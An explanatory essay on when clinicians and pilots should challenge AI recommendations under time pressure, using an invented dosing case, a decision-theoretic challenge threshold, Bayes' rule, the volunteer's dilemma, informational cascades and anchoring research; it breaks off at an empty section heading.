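# Human willingness to challenge AI recommendations in time-critical team decisions

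## What counts as a challenge, and how one can fail

Pilots, surgeons, intensive-care staff and others who work in teams under time pressure increasingly act on software recommendations, some of which are wrong. Whether a wrong recommendation does harm depends partly on whether anyone in the team objects before it takes effect. Research on this question draws on aviation psychology, patient safety and the study of how people use computer advice. It concerns time-critical decisions, which lose noticeable value in the seconds or minutes it would take to check them. Because of this delay, a needless objection can do as much damage as failing to object to a wrong recommendation.

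An invented case will help define the terms. A woman on a hospital ward has a severe infection, and her blood pressure is falling. An AI system recommends a dose of a drug to raise it. The junior doctor at the bedside thinks the dose is about double what a patient this size should get, and suspects that the system is using an old body weight. She isn't sure. The system has processed blood results that she has only glanced at, and its doses have been right all week. The senior doctor has looked at the screen, nodded, and reached for the pump.

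A challenge is an open attempt to stop, question or change a recommendation or action before it takes effect. The junior doctor would be making one if she said that the dose looks twice as high as it should be and asked what weight the system is using. A challenge doesn't have to be an accusation, or even correct, but it has to reach the people who are about to act while they can still change the dose.

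If she keeps the thought to herself, it remains a private doubt, and the infusion starts as if she had noticed nothing. A trainee in *Exploring human factors that affect patient safety in dentistry*, an interview study of hospital staff, described this state: "you notice issues but you hesitate because you don't want to seem disrespectful."

She could also nod and then set the pump to half the dose. This silent non-compliance changes what happens to the patient, but nobody else learns that she disagreed. If she has the weight wrong, nobody can correct her. And when the blood pressure fails to rise, the senior doctor will reason from a dose the patient never received.

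She could also escalate by ringing the on-call pharmacist. Escalation means taking a doubt to someone more senior or seeking a second opinion instead of settling it alone. It overlaps with challenge when she asks the senior doctor to wait while she rings. If she slips out to call without asking for a delay, the drug may be running before anyone picks up.

Speaking up is a broader term than challenge and covers voicing any concern to someone who can act on it. Organisational researchers call this voice, and its absence silence. *Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition that includes ideas and suggestions as well as problems, so a nurse who proposes a better layout for the drug trolley is also speaking up. Clinical definitions tend to be narrower. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a study of cancer-care staff, uses one that requires persistence "until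 there is a clear resolution", which would exclude a doctor who raises a concern about a dose once and then drops it.

Silence is harder to identify. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues, 2023) notes that people can speak and withhold at the same time, for instance by making a bland general remark instead of the specific objection. Silence also requires that the person has a concern to withhold. When Noort, Reader and Gillespie coded cockpit transcripts for *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (2021), they did not count quiet moments as silence, because a transcript does not show whether a quiet pilot was worried.

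The two doctors are separated by an authority gradient, the difference in rank, experience or status between the person who doubts and the person who decides. The idea comes from aviation and entered medicine through the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*, according to *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*. A gradient is steep when one person holds the power and shallow when the team shares it. *Authority Gradients*, a reference article for aviation staff, says that a crisis may call for a steep gradient, and that a leader who waits for everybody's agreement will decide extremely slowly. But under a steep gradient the leader decides without the team's input, as the NHS Leadership Academy's *Leadership as Position* notes.

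### Four outcomes

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the team can accept or reject it.

| | The team accepts the advice | The team rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | The patient gets the correct dose | Under-reliance: the patient goes without the correct dose, or gets it late |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance: the patient gets a harmful dose | The patient escapes the harmful dose |

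Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define the two errors this way and argue that a person's rate of agreement with an AI measures neither. If the AI is right 95 times in 100, someone who accepts every recommendation without reading it will appear to perform very well without having exercised any judgement.

Some researchers also record what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as abandoning a correct first answer for wrong advice. The junior doctor, who had a dose in mind, could make that error. The senior doctor never worked out a dose, so the paper's scheme does not cover that case, which may be the more common one in fast work.

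*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured both errors in teams that answered quiz questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from the AI, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The second figure rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer. Because the percentages have different bases, they can be used to compare the rates of the two errors but not the number of mistakes. Quiz conditions also differ greatly from those on a hospital ward.

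A challenge is not yet a rejection. If the junior doctor asks about the weight and the senior doctor reads out the correct one, the right dose goes in ten seconds late and little is lost. Still, the seconds add up over a shift, and a question asked under pressure can tip a team into dropping advice that it should have taken. A high rate of challenge is therefore no virtue in itself. Imagine a hundred recommendations, five of them wrong, and two doctors who each question ten. One catches all five errors. The other catches none, and has held up ten correct treatments. Their challenge rates are identical. (Whether a given doubt is worth voicing depends on the challenge threshold, the probability of error above which objecting is worth its expected cost.)

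Challengers are sometimes wrong. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, studied 45 flight-deck conversations before crashes and near misses and found a few concerns that listeners were right to refuse. They also give a hospital example, in which a junior doctor voices a wrong diagnosis and a colleague who agrees with it adds to the risk.

Over-reliance is the worse error where a safe fallback exists. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that it is worse for community health workers, because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, whereas one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. The woman on the ward has no safe fallback. Rejecting a right dose would prolong her falling blood pressure and could kill her, just as accepting a wrong one could.

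Automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, leads to over-reliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People then make commission errors, following a wrong recommendation, or omission errors, missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both in an experiment with prescribing software. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without any alerts. The table above does not cover omission errors because they involve no recommendation to accept or reject, and so nothing to challenge.

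### From a doubt to a stopped action

For a team to stop a wrong recommendation, someone has to notice that something is off, doubt the recommendation enough to think an objection worthwhile, and speak up. Whoever controls the action then has to take in the objection and respond to it, and all of this has to happen in time. If any one of these five conditions fails, the error gets through.

A near miss in 2017, whose radio exchange Pandolfo and colleagues reproduce, shows how a challenge can be raised and answered and still fail. The crew of Air Canada flight 759, approaching San Francisco, had lined up with a taxiway full of waiting aircraft instead of the runway beside it. They saw lights they did not expect and were doubtful enough to ask the tower to confirm their clearance to land. The controller answered only the question they had asked, correctly telling them that nobody else was on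 the runway, and they carried on towards the taxiway. Then a pilot in one of the waiting aircraft broke in on the open frequency, saying, "He's on the taxiway!" The controller ordered the crew to abandon the landing, and they passed directly over that pilot's aircraft. The answer to the crew's own challenge had left their mistake uncorrected, and it took a second challenge, from someone with a better view, to stop the landing.

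In other cases, no second challenge prevented the accident. Noort and colleagues report that the flight engineer on Kalitta 808, a cargo flight, warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew searched for a strobe light; the aircraft stalled and crashed. On a US Air Force flight, the co-pilot remarked on the number of birds and the captain agreed, but the crew reacted too slowly, and 24 people died. Crews voiced some safety concern in all but two of the 172 accidents that Noort and colleagues examined. Speaking up clearly does not always prevent an accident, but a sample of only accidents cannot show how often it did.

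### What the machine puts out

In the invented case, the AI only recommends a dose. Nothing happens until a person acts on the recommendation, so challenging it amounts to asking that person to wait.

An alarm, by contrast, signals that something may be wrong and leaves the remedy to people. *The AI Colleague* (Yuh, Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a system at UC San Diego Health that monitors more than 150 patient variables for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the risk is high, it alerts a nurse, who assesses the alert and contacts a physician, and the two decide together whether to treat. Here the machine's output is the challenge, and people may fail to respond to it. *Authority Gradients* lists such a case from 2022, in which an airliner approached Bukoba, on Lake Victoria, in bad weather. The crew did not correct the rate of descent despite three automated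 alerts and the first officer's calls to reduce it. They reacted only to a final "pull up" warning, too late, and 19 people died.

Some outputs are instructions that users are trained to obey. The standard example is the resolution advisory, an instruction from an aircraft's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) to climb, descend or change vertical speed. Regulators and airlines decided in advance that pilots should follow it promptly because a collision may be seconds away, so it is usually a mistake for a pilot to question it in flight.

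Finally, a machine may act by itself unless someone vetoes the action. Bienefeld and colleagues observed 45 intensive-care teams in a simulator with a ventilator of roughly this kind. It continuously adjusts a patient's breathing support, a task that doctors and nurses used to perform. Suppose the infusion pump on the ward set itself to the AI's dose after thirty seconds unless somebody pressed stop. If the junior doctor had doubts but hesitated to voice them, the treatment would go ahead. The same hesitation would delay the treatment if the AI only gave advice.

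### Why the evidence comes from cockpits and hospitals

Most of the evidence comes from aviation and acute medicine because both put people of unequal rank together in fast, dangerous work, and both rehearse emergencies in simulators. Aviation also has cockpit voice recorders, which preserve what people said. In most other settings, researchers rely on surveys, interviews and imagined scenarios, as *Walking the Plank* points out. Such scenarios occur in real life in hospitals, where trainees are often the doctors most continuously at the bedside but have little authority, as *Conflict in intensive care units* observes. *Patient safety in dentistry* notes that pilots, unlike doctors, are often harmed by their own decisions.

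Aviation also produced the best-known remedy, crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to use everyone's knowledge, whatever their rank. *The Tenerife moment in health professions’ education* traces CRM to the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife. Before the collision, a flight engineer questioned whether the runway was clear and then backed down. Airlines began to adopt CRM in the early 1980s, and hospitals later borrowed from it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines CRM broadly in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), where the "available resources" include hardware and information as well as people.

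The same document sets out the two roles in a cockpit. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the path, the aircraft's systems and the other pilot's actions, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The roles do not follow rank, so the pilot whose job is to object may well be the junior of the two. *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making* found that arrangement in most of the serious events it examined. Under the FAA's guidance, if the pilot monitoring calls "one dot high", meaning slightly above the correct approach path, the pilot flying should reply "correcting" and promptly correct the path. After two calls without a response, the pilot monitoring may take control if the airline's procedures provide for it and safety requires it.

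Much of this evidence concerns people challenging other people, and researchers have yet to test whether it applies to AI. An AI system cannot take offence or write a bad reference, so the junior doctor should risk less by objecting to it. But the senior doctor has already nodded, so the junior doctor would be contradicting both, and Yuh and colleagues warn that a phrase like "the algorithm says" can shift an authority gradient. They propose training teams to question an algorithm as routinely as they would a senior colleague's plan, but they do not test this proposal. People also disagree about where an AI stands in the hierarchy. One worker in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) likened an AI agent to an intern with nine people giving it orders, while another had noticed that some colleagues dislike taking orders from an AI agent. Experiments on AI advice are more directly relevant,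 but 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, who lack both a senior doctor's experience and a junior doctor's reasons for keeping quiet.

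## When a challenge is worth its cost

The junior doctor has perhaps ten seconds to ask about the dose. If she keeps quiet and the dose is wrong, the patient is harmed. If she speaks and the dose is right, the patient waits longer for an urgently needed drug. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the better option is the one with the smaller expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

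Her decision involves seven quantities. The units are arbitrary, with the harm from a wrong dose set at 100.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that the advice is wrong | Unknown |
| L | The loss if the team carries out wrong advice | 100 |
| q | The chance that a challenge corrects wrong advice | 0.8 |
| r | The chance that a challenge overturns right advice | 0.1 |
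| M | The loss if it does | 50 |
| D | The cost of the delay | 4 |
| K | The personal cost to the challenger | 0 |

If she says nothing, the expected loss is pL. If she speaks, the advice may be wrong and her challenge may fail to correct it, which contributes p(1 − q)L. Or the advice may be right and her challenge may overturn it, which contributes (1 − p)rM. She incurs D and K in either case, because a patient with falling blood pressure needs some dose soon, whichever dose is correct. A challenge is therefore worthwhile when

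pL > p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)rM + D + K

Subtracting p(1 − q)L from both sides leaves pqL on the left. Adding prM to both sides then gives p(qL + rM) > D + K + rM, and so

p > (D + K + rM) / (qL + rM)

The right-hand side is the challenge threshold. With the values in the table, it is (4 + 0 + 5) / (80 + 5), or about 0.11. The junior doctor should speak up if she thinks the chance that the dose is wrong is more than about one in nine, so she can have good reason to object even when she thinks the AI is probably right.

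Changing one condition at a time moves the threshold a long way. If the senior doctor humiliates people who interrupt, and the junior doctor puts the cost to herself at 20, the threshold rises to 29/85, or 0.34. If nobody humiliates anyone but the patient's heart may stop within a minute, so that the delay costs 30, the threshold is 35/85, or 0.41. If there is time but the senior doctor hardly ever listens, so that q is 0.1 and r is 0, the threshold is 4/10, or 0.40. The junior doctor is almost equally reluctant to speak in all three cases, and someone who saw only that she kept quiet could not tell them apart. The cases call for different responses, though. Protecting her from humiliation does nothing if the senior doctor ignores her anyway, and when the delay is that dangerous, her silence may be correct.

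When D + K is greater than qL, the threshold passes 1, and even certainty that the advice is wrong would not justify a challenge, because objecting would lose more than it could save. Decisions with only seconds left can come close to this point, which fits the practice of training pilots to obey a resolution advisory without debate. By contrast, a question such as "what weight is it using?" might add one unit of delay and carry no risk of overturning a correct dose. With D at 1 and r at 0, the threshold falls to 1/80, so almost any doubt justifies asking.

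### The team's threshold and the individual's

The junior doctor's interests differ from the team's only in K, her embarrassment. It counts for something, since she is part of the team, but it doesn't harm the patient, and a hospital would give it less weight than she does. If the hospital leaves it out, its threshold stays at 0.11 while hers is 0.34. The gap is K/(qL + rM), or 20/85 here.

If there is a 30% chance that the dose is wrong, the patient's expected loss is 30 units when the junior doctor stays silent. If she challenges the dose, it is 13.5 units: 6 from errors that the challenge fails to correct, 3.5 from correct doses that it overturns and 4 from the delay. Challenging therefore saves the patient 16.5 units, but the doctor loses 20. If she gives her own loss the same weight as the patient's, she keeps quiet, although the team would gain if she spoke.

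This still assumes she gives the patient's loss full weight. If she gives it only half, K counts double by comparison, and her threshold rises to 49/85, or 0.58. K can also be negative, if she expects more blame for keeping quiet than for speaking. Legal liability can raise or lower K. A hospital that wants more well-founded challenges can therefore reduce the penalty for speaking or increase the penalty for silence. But if a heavier penalty for silence pushes K far enough below zero, her threshold drops below the team's, and she will question doses she ought to let through.

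### What a disagreement is evidence of

The junior doctor still does not know p. She knows only that the dose looks wrong to her. How likely this makes an AI error depends on how often the AI errs and how often she disagrees with it when it is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines these two rates.

Suppose the AI errs in 5% of its recommendations. The junior doctor disagrees with 80% of its errors and, because she makes mistakes too, with 10% of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong and she disputes 40 of those. The other 950 are right and she disputes 95 of them. She has disagreed 135 times, and the AI was wrong in 40 of those cases, or 30%. If e is the AI's error rate, the general formula is

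chance of error given a disagreement = 0.8e / (0.8e + 0.1(1 − e))

| AI's error rate | Wrong outputs she disputes, per 1,000 | Correct outputs she disputes, per 1,000 | Chance that a disputed output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The doctor is equally skilled in every row, and only the AI's error rate changes. At 20%, her disagreement clears every threshold so far. At 5%, it clears the team's threshold of 0.11 but none of the higher ones, so a cost to herself of 20, a near deadline or an inattentive senior doctor would each be enough to make silence the better choice. At 1%, even a doctor who faces no personal cost should not voice a disagreement of this kind.

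When AI errors are rare, the chance that a doctor disagrees when the AI is wrong can differ greatly from the chance that the AI is wrong when she disagrees. If she catches 80% of the AI's errors, she may wrongly assume that 80% of her disagreements are correct.

### What better AI does to the right rate of challenge

As the AI improves, the junior doctor should challenge it less often, even though she will disagree with it at nearly the same rate. She disagrees with 13.5% of its outputs when it errs 5% of the time and 10.7% when it errs 1% of the time, because most of her disagreements are with correct outputs. If she has nothing to lose personally, she should stop voicing ordinary disagreements when the AI's error rate drops below about 1.5%. If challenging carries a personal penalty of 20, she will stop at about 6%. As the error rate falls from 6% to 1.5%, she therefore stays quiet even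 though the team still needs to hear from her.

Her doubts also vary in strength. Another patient's name at the top of the screen is much stronger evidence of an error than a vague feeling that the dose is high, because the wrong name hardly ever appears when the advice is right. Suppose she has a check that catches only 40% of errors but raises a false alarm on just one in 200 correct outputs. If the AI errs 1% of the time, an output that fails the check has a 45% chance of being wrong, well above the threshold. As AI gets more accurate, she therefore has less reason to object on a general impression, but her reason to object on specific evidence remains largely intact.

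The accuracy of such systems depends on the task. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published in October, describes a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to revise its diagnosis using what Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes as a simulated panel of clinical experts. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them; on more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026),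 an OpenAI model also matched and often outperformed doctors in a separate study that included real emergency patients.

Error rates of 17% and 20% are high enough to justify many challenges, but with a system this accurate and given the physicians' own scores, asking for a check is usually much better than proposing a different diagnosis. Suppose that on the complex cases the system's mistakes and the physician's are unrelated, and that two wrong diagnoses always differ. When the two disagree, the system is wrong 24% of the time, which is easily enough to justify another test. But the physician is right in only 9% of these disagreements, so replacing the system's diagnosis with the physician's would lower the chance of being right from 76% to 9%. In practice, the cases the system gets wrong are probably harder than average for physicians too, which would make the replacement even worse.

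The benchmark compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, on simulated cases, and it did not measure patient outcomes. An average over hundreds of cases also does not give p for one patient. A dosing system could be right 99% of the time overall but nearly always wrong when the body weight on file is years old. If the junior doctor suspects the weight is old, she needs the error rate for patients with old weights, which perhaps nobody has measured.

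### When several people could speak

Often the junior doctor is not the only person who could object. A nurse and a pharmacist at the same bedside may have the same doubt, and the patient needs only one person to voice it. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed such situations as a game in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but those who act benefit less than those who don't.

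Let N people share a doubt. Each gains U if anyone speaks, and each speaker pays K. Let s be the chance that any one of them stays silent. A person who speaks gets U − K for certain. A person who stays silent gets U unless all the others stay silent too, which has a chance of s^(N − 1), so silence is worth U(1 − s^(N − 1)) on average. If speaking were worth more, everyone would speak, and each would then do better to leave it to the others. If silence were worth more, nobody would speak, and each would then do better to speak up. The only stable point at which everyone behaves alike is where the two are equal:

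U − K = U(1 − s^(N − 1)), and so s = (K/U)^(1/(N − 1))

The chance that nobody speaks is s^N, or (K/U)^(N/(N − 1)).

Suppose a challenge is worth U = 50 and the speaker loses K = 10 by making it, a ratio of 0.2. (On the ward, a doubt with a 67% chance of being right is worth about 48.) A person who is alone always speaks. With two people, each stays silent 20% of the time, and both do so 4% of the time. With four, each stays silent 58% of the time, and the chance that nobody speaks is about 12%. That chance is 17% with ten people and approaches 20% as the group grows. In this model, adding people makes each person so much less likely to speak that the whole group is more likely to stay silent. Each person's average payoff is U − K, the same as if they had spoken at once, so nobody gains by waiting.

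Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, tested the predictions in laboratory groups of different sizes. People volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often, which was the opposite of the prediction. The model seems to be right that people are tempted to leave the task to others, but it seems to overestimate how often large groups end up with no volunteer. *Let George Do It* likewise says that large groups that have overcome the problem are not hard to find.

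In Diekmann's game, everyone chooses at once, but in a cockpit or at a bedside, people can see whether somebody else is about to speak. Weesie (1994) showed in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that people then choose how long to wait in the hope that another person goes first, while the delay harms everyone more the longer it lasts. In fast work, this matters even if someone always speaks eventually. If four people each give the others five seconds, a sound objection may come after the pump has started.

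The game also has N solutions, one for each person, in which that person always speaks and the others never need to. Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually cannot reach these solutions without coordination. Airlines coordinate in advance by making one pilot the pilot monitoring. A hospital team could do the same by naming one person to question the AI's doses. People then don't wait for each other to speak, but the others may stop looking for errors, leaving the team dependent on that one person to notice them.

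### When silence looks like agreement

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that everyone shares the same doubt. More often, each person has only a private impression and infers the others' impressions from their actions. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that these inferences can quickly mislead a group even when everyone reasons correctly and nobody minds disagreeing.

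In a simple model, doctors consider a treatment one after another, and it is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each has a private impression that is correct 70% of the time. Each sees whether earlier doctors approved or rejected the treatment, but not why. The first doctor follows her own impression and, say, approves. If the second doctor's impression is favourable, he approves as well. If it is unfavourable, he has one opinion for and one against, so he tosses a coin. If both approve and the treatment looks wrong to a third doctor, she should still approve it, because the chance that it is right is 57%, even allowing for the possible coin toss and her own impression. Later doctors therefore learn nothing about her impression from her approval, so the fourth doctor is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after that. This is an informational cascade, in which people follow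 those before them regardless of their own information.

By Bikhchandani and colleagues' formulas, a long line of such doctors settles on the right answer about 75% of the time and on the wrong answer about 25%. That is barely better than one doctor alone. Nine doctors who voted without seeing each other's votes would reach the right answer by majority about 90% of the time. The doctors in the line collectively know enough to do better, but the later doctors' answers don't reveal what they know.

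Tonsil removal is the paper's main medical illustration. Surgeons performed it on millions of children, mostly without need and without controlled studies to support it. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others three times the rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion. The pattern fits a cascade, though training and custom could also have produced it, and it grew over decades. The paper's practical conclusion, that it may be wise to withhold the first doctor's opinion from the second, still applies at the bedside.

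Cascades are also fragile. The agreement rests on the first few opinions, however many people join in, so a little new public information can break it. If five people have nodded at the dose, the junior doctor may feel that she is contradicting five judgements when she is contradicting only one or two. Saying "That weight is from March" may be enough to make the others think for themselves. Giving a reason matters because, in the model, people who can see each other's evidence as well as their verdicts eventually correct a wrong start.

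When an AI gives its recommendation first and the whole team sees it, members may go along with it without revealing their doubts. Bikhchandani and colleagues were not writing about AI, but they proved that public information released before the first person decides can leave some people worse off. It informs everyone, but it also makes the early decisions less revealing to those who decide later. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and three doctors have independent impressions that are each right 70% of the time. A doctor who disagrees with the AI should still think it has a 79% chance of being right, so she goes along with it, and the other two reason likewise. Yet if all three disagree, the chance that the AI is wrong is 59%. Together they have enough evidence to reject the advice, but they won't discover this if each of them goes along with the AI without mentioning her own impression.

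A slightly more accurate AI can make a team less accurate. If the AI is right 69% of the time, the first doctor, who is right 70% of the time on her own, follows her own judgment. The second doctor can then combine the AI's recommendation, her judgment and his own, and he is right about 78% of the time. If the AI is right 71% of the time, the first doctor defers to it, as does everyone after her, so each of them is right only 71% of the time. This loss occurs only over a limited range of AI accuracy, since an AI that is right 90% of the time outperforms both teams on its own. Still, a hospital cannot assume that every improvement in the AI will improve the team.

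Much of the trouble comes from letting people only accept or reject the AI's advice. A doctor who disagrees with an AI that is right 90% of the time should not reject its advice, but the 21% chance that it is wrong is above the ward's 11% threshold for a challenge. She should say that the recommendation looks high to her, then go along with it if nobody else has doubts. That remark would bring the other two doctors' doubts into the open. A personal cost of 20 would raise her threshold to 34% and silence her again, so a modest fear of embarrassment in each doctor can keep all three from voicing their doubts.

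### Reputation and who should speak first

People who speak in front of colleagues usually want to look competent, which can also lead them to conform. In a 1990 model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, a manager may copy an earlier manager's decision to protect his reputation for ability. The model assumes that able people tend to receive the same information, so a lone dissenter looks less able.

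*Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) drops that assumption and still finds that experts hide dissent. Its experts speak in turn and care only about how well informed they will look once the truth comes out. An expert whose impression is right 70% of the time will report it honestly only if the group's current belief lies between 30% and 70%. Outside that range, an expert with a contrary impression concludes that it is probably mistaken and voices the expected view instead. If everyone thinks an AI's recommendation is 90% likely to be right, the group is outside that range before anyone speaks. Experts who are right 70% of the time then all endorse the advice, and listeners who understand the situation learn nothing from the endorsements.

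Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that an expert who simply wanted her own recommendation to be correct would behave in the same way, so these experts don't have to be cowardly or vain. An expert who shared the team's goals and cared only about its final decision would always report what she saw. So asking each person "is the dose right?" invites them to agree with the AI, while asking "did anything look wrong to you?" seeks the evidence that the others lack.

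The order in which people speak also matters. If the best-informed person speaks first, and the others' combined evidence could outweigh hers, none of them can credibly disagree afterwards and the team may lose a correct majority. An old remedy is to have junior members speak first, as judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, did in capital cases. When there are two experts and the group starts out undecided, this order brings out both opinions.

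With four experts, speaking in order from weakest to strongest can lead the team to the wrong decision. Ottaviani and Sørensen give an example in which the experts are right about 63%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time. The three weaker experts favour an action and the strongest opposes it, and on the combined evidence the team should go ahead. Once the first two have spoken in favour, the 74% expert would agree whatever she had seen, so the team learns nothing from her agreement. The 83% expert then objects, which outweighs the first two opinions, and the team wrongly abandons the action. If the 74% expert had spoken last, after the objection, her support would have been informative and would have reversed the decision. With five or more experts of nearly equal ability, no speaking order reveals all the relevant information.

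Asking everyone at once, in private, solves the problem when the group begins undecided, but it works less well when the AI's advice is already on the screen. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, the senior doctor 85% and the junior doctor 70%, and both doctors think the advice is wrong. Asked privately, the junior doctor would still endorse it, because her impression is weaker evidence than the AI's output. If the senior doctor objects first, the evidence for and against the advice is close to even, and the junior doctor's opinion becomes worth giving. A team therefore does well to collect opinions separately, or from junior members first, before the advice appears, but may need its most accurate member to speak first afterwards.

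If the AI is right 90% of the time, even this senior doctor would not speak against it. The surest way to get independent opinions is then to collect them before anyone sees the AI's advice, but the ward may not have time for this. Alternatively, the team can change someone's incentives. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an expert with a known bias against the favoured action can still be credible when a neutral expert would go along with that action, if the bias isn't extreme. A team member whose job is to look for faults in the AI's advice has a mild bias of this kind.

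### Where the models fail

The formula can show which circumstances ought to change people's behaviour, and a hospital can use it in advance to decide what staff should question and how. It cannot describe how people decide at the bedside, where nobody computes 9/85. People who have to act within seconds go mostly by habit, training and a sense of how the others will react.

A rough range for the stakes is also often enough, even though the junior doctor cannot measure a patient's injury and her own embarrassment on one scale. Suppose the loss from a wrong dose could be between 50 and 200, with the other values unchanged and no personal loss to her from challenging. The threshold then lies between 5% and 20%. Anywhere in that range, a 30% chance of error justifies a challenge and a 3% chance does not. The exact loss matters only when the chance of error is between 5% and 20%.

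A more serious weakness is that the cascade and reputation models treat each person's impression as independent, but doctors who trained together and read the same chart will tend to make the same mistakes. If the old weight is in the patient's record, it may mislead the AI, the nurse and the pharmacist, and three people who agree with the AI then add very little evidence that it is right.

The threshold also leaves out the effects of a challenge on later decisions. If a doctor objects needlessly, her team may ignore her next objection. If her chance of correcting an error drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold nearly doubles, from 0.11 to 0.20. But a challenge that uncovers an old weight may protect every later patient whose record has the same fault. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger.

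Finally, a nurse may object because she believes she owes it to the patient, without weighing the consequences for herself. An economist could model her sense of duty as a penalty for silence, which makes K negative. But a model with such a term could be made to fit any behaviour after the fact, so it would predict none. The calculation in the volunteer's dilemma also fails here, because it assumes that each person relies on the others to speak up. Someone who regards speaking up as her own duty does not feel less obliged because three colleagues are present.

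## How an AI recommendation changes a person's confidence

People often see an AI's recommendation before they form their own judgment, and it can affect where they look next, which answer comes to mind and how sure they feel. If the junior doctor sees the AI's dose first, she may miss an error that she would have caught on her own. The calculations so far left out this effect. They assumed that she disputes 80% of the AI's wrong doses, as if her ability to spot errors were fixed, which would be realistic if she worked out every dose herself before looking at the screen.

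### Why a doubt may never form

One reason is that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information", according to an argument by Skitka and colleagues quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine.

In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Without the prompts, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. With them, the figure fell to 39%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the prompts. The study was small, and its cases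 contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the eye movements suggest that many readers never suspected that the AI had missed anything, so encouraging them to speak up would not have helped.

The other reason is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to land near a number the person has already seen. Suppose the junior doctor would have chosen 10 micrograms a minute without a suggestion. If the AI recommends 20, she may start there and lower the dose only until it seems plausible, stopping at 16. Or she may look for reasons the dose might be 20, notice the low blood pressure, and not consider the patient's weight. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) offer this second kind of explanation for physicians' errors in reading chest X-rays, proposing that a suggested diagnosis may direct attention to the features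 that fit it.

### Measuring how far people move

Where people give a number before and after seeing the advice, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the junior doctor writes down 10, sees the AI's 20 and settles on 15, the weight is (15 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.5. It is 0 if she stays at 10 and 1 if she adopts 20.

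The formula measures how far she moved but not whether she should have. A weight of 0.5 halves her error if the correct dose is 20, but puts her 5 micrograms out if her original dose of 10 was correct. An average weight can also hide differences between doctors. The mean is 0.5 whether ten doctors all split the difference or five ignore the AI and five copy it. If the doctors' initial doses were correct and the AI recommended double, the first group would give every patient one and a half times the correct dose, while the second would give half the patients twice the correct dose.

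When the AI's dose matches her first estimate, the formula divides by zero and gives no result. But the agreement may still have made her more confident in a dose she had only guessed at.

Many clinical decisions don't involve a numerical estimate that AI advice could shift, so researchers count changed answers instead. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, found 18 studies that measured what clinicians did with AI advice. Eight measured agreement with the AI, and seven measured changes of decision, five of them by counting switches in a choice between two options.

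### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

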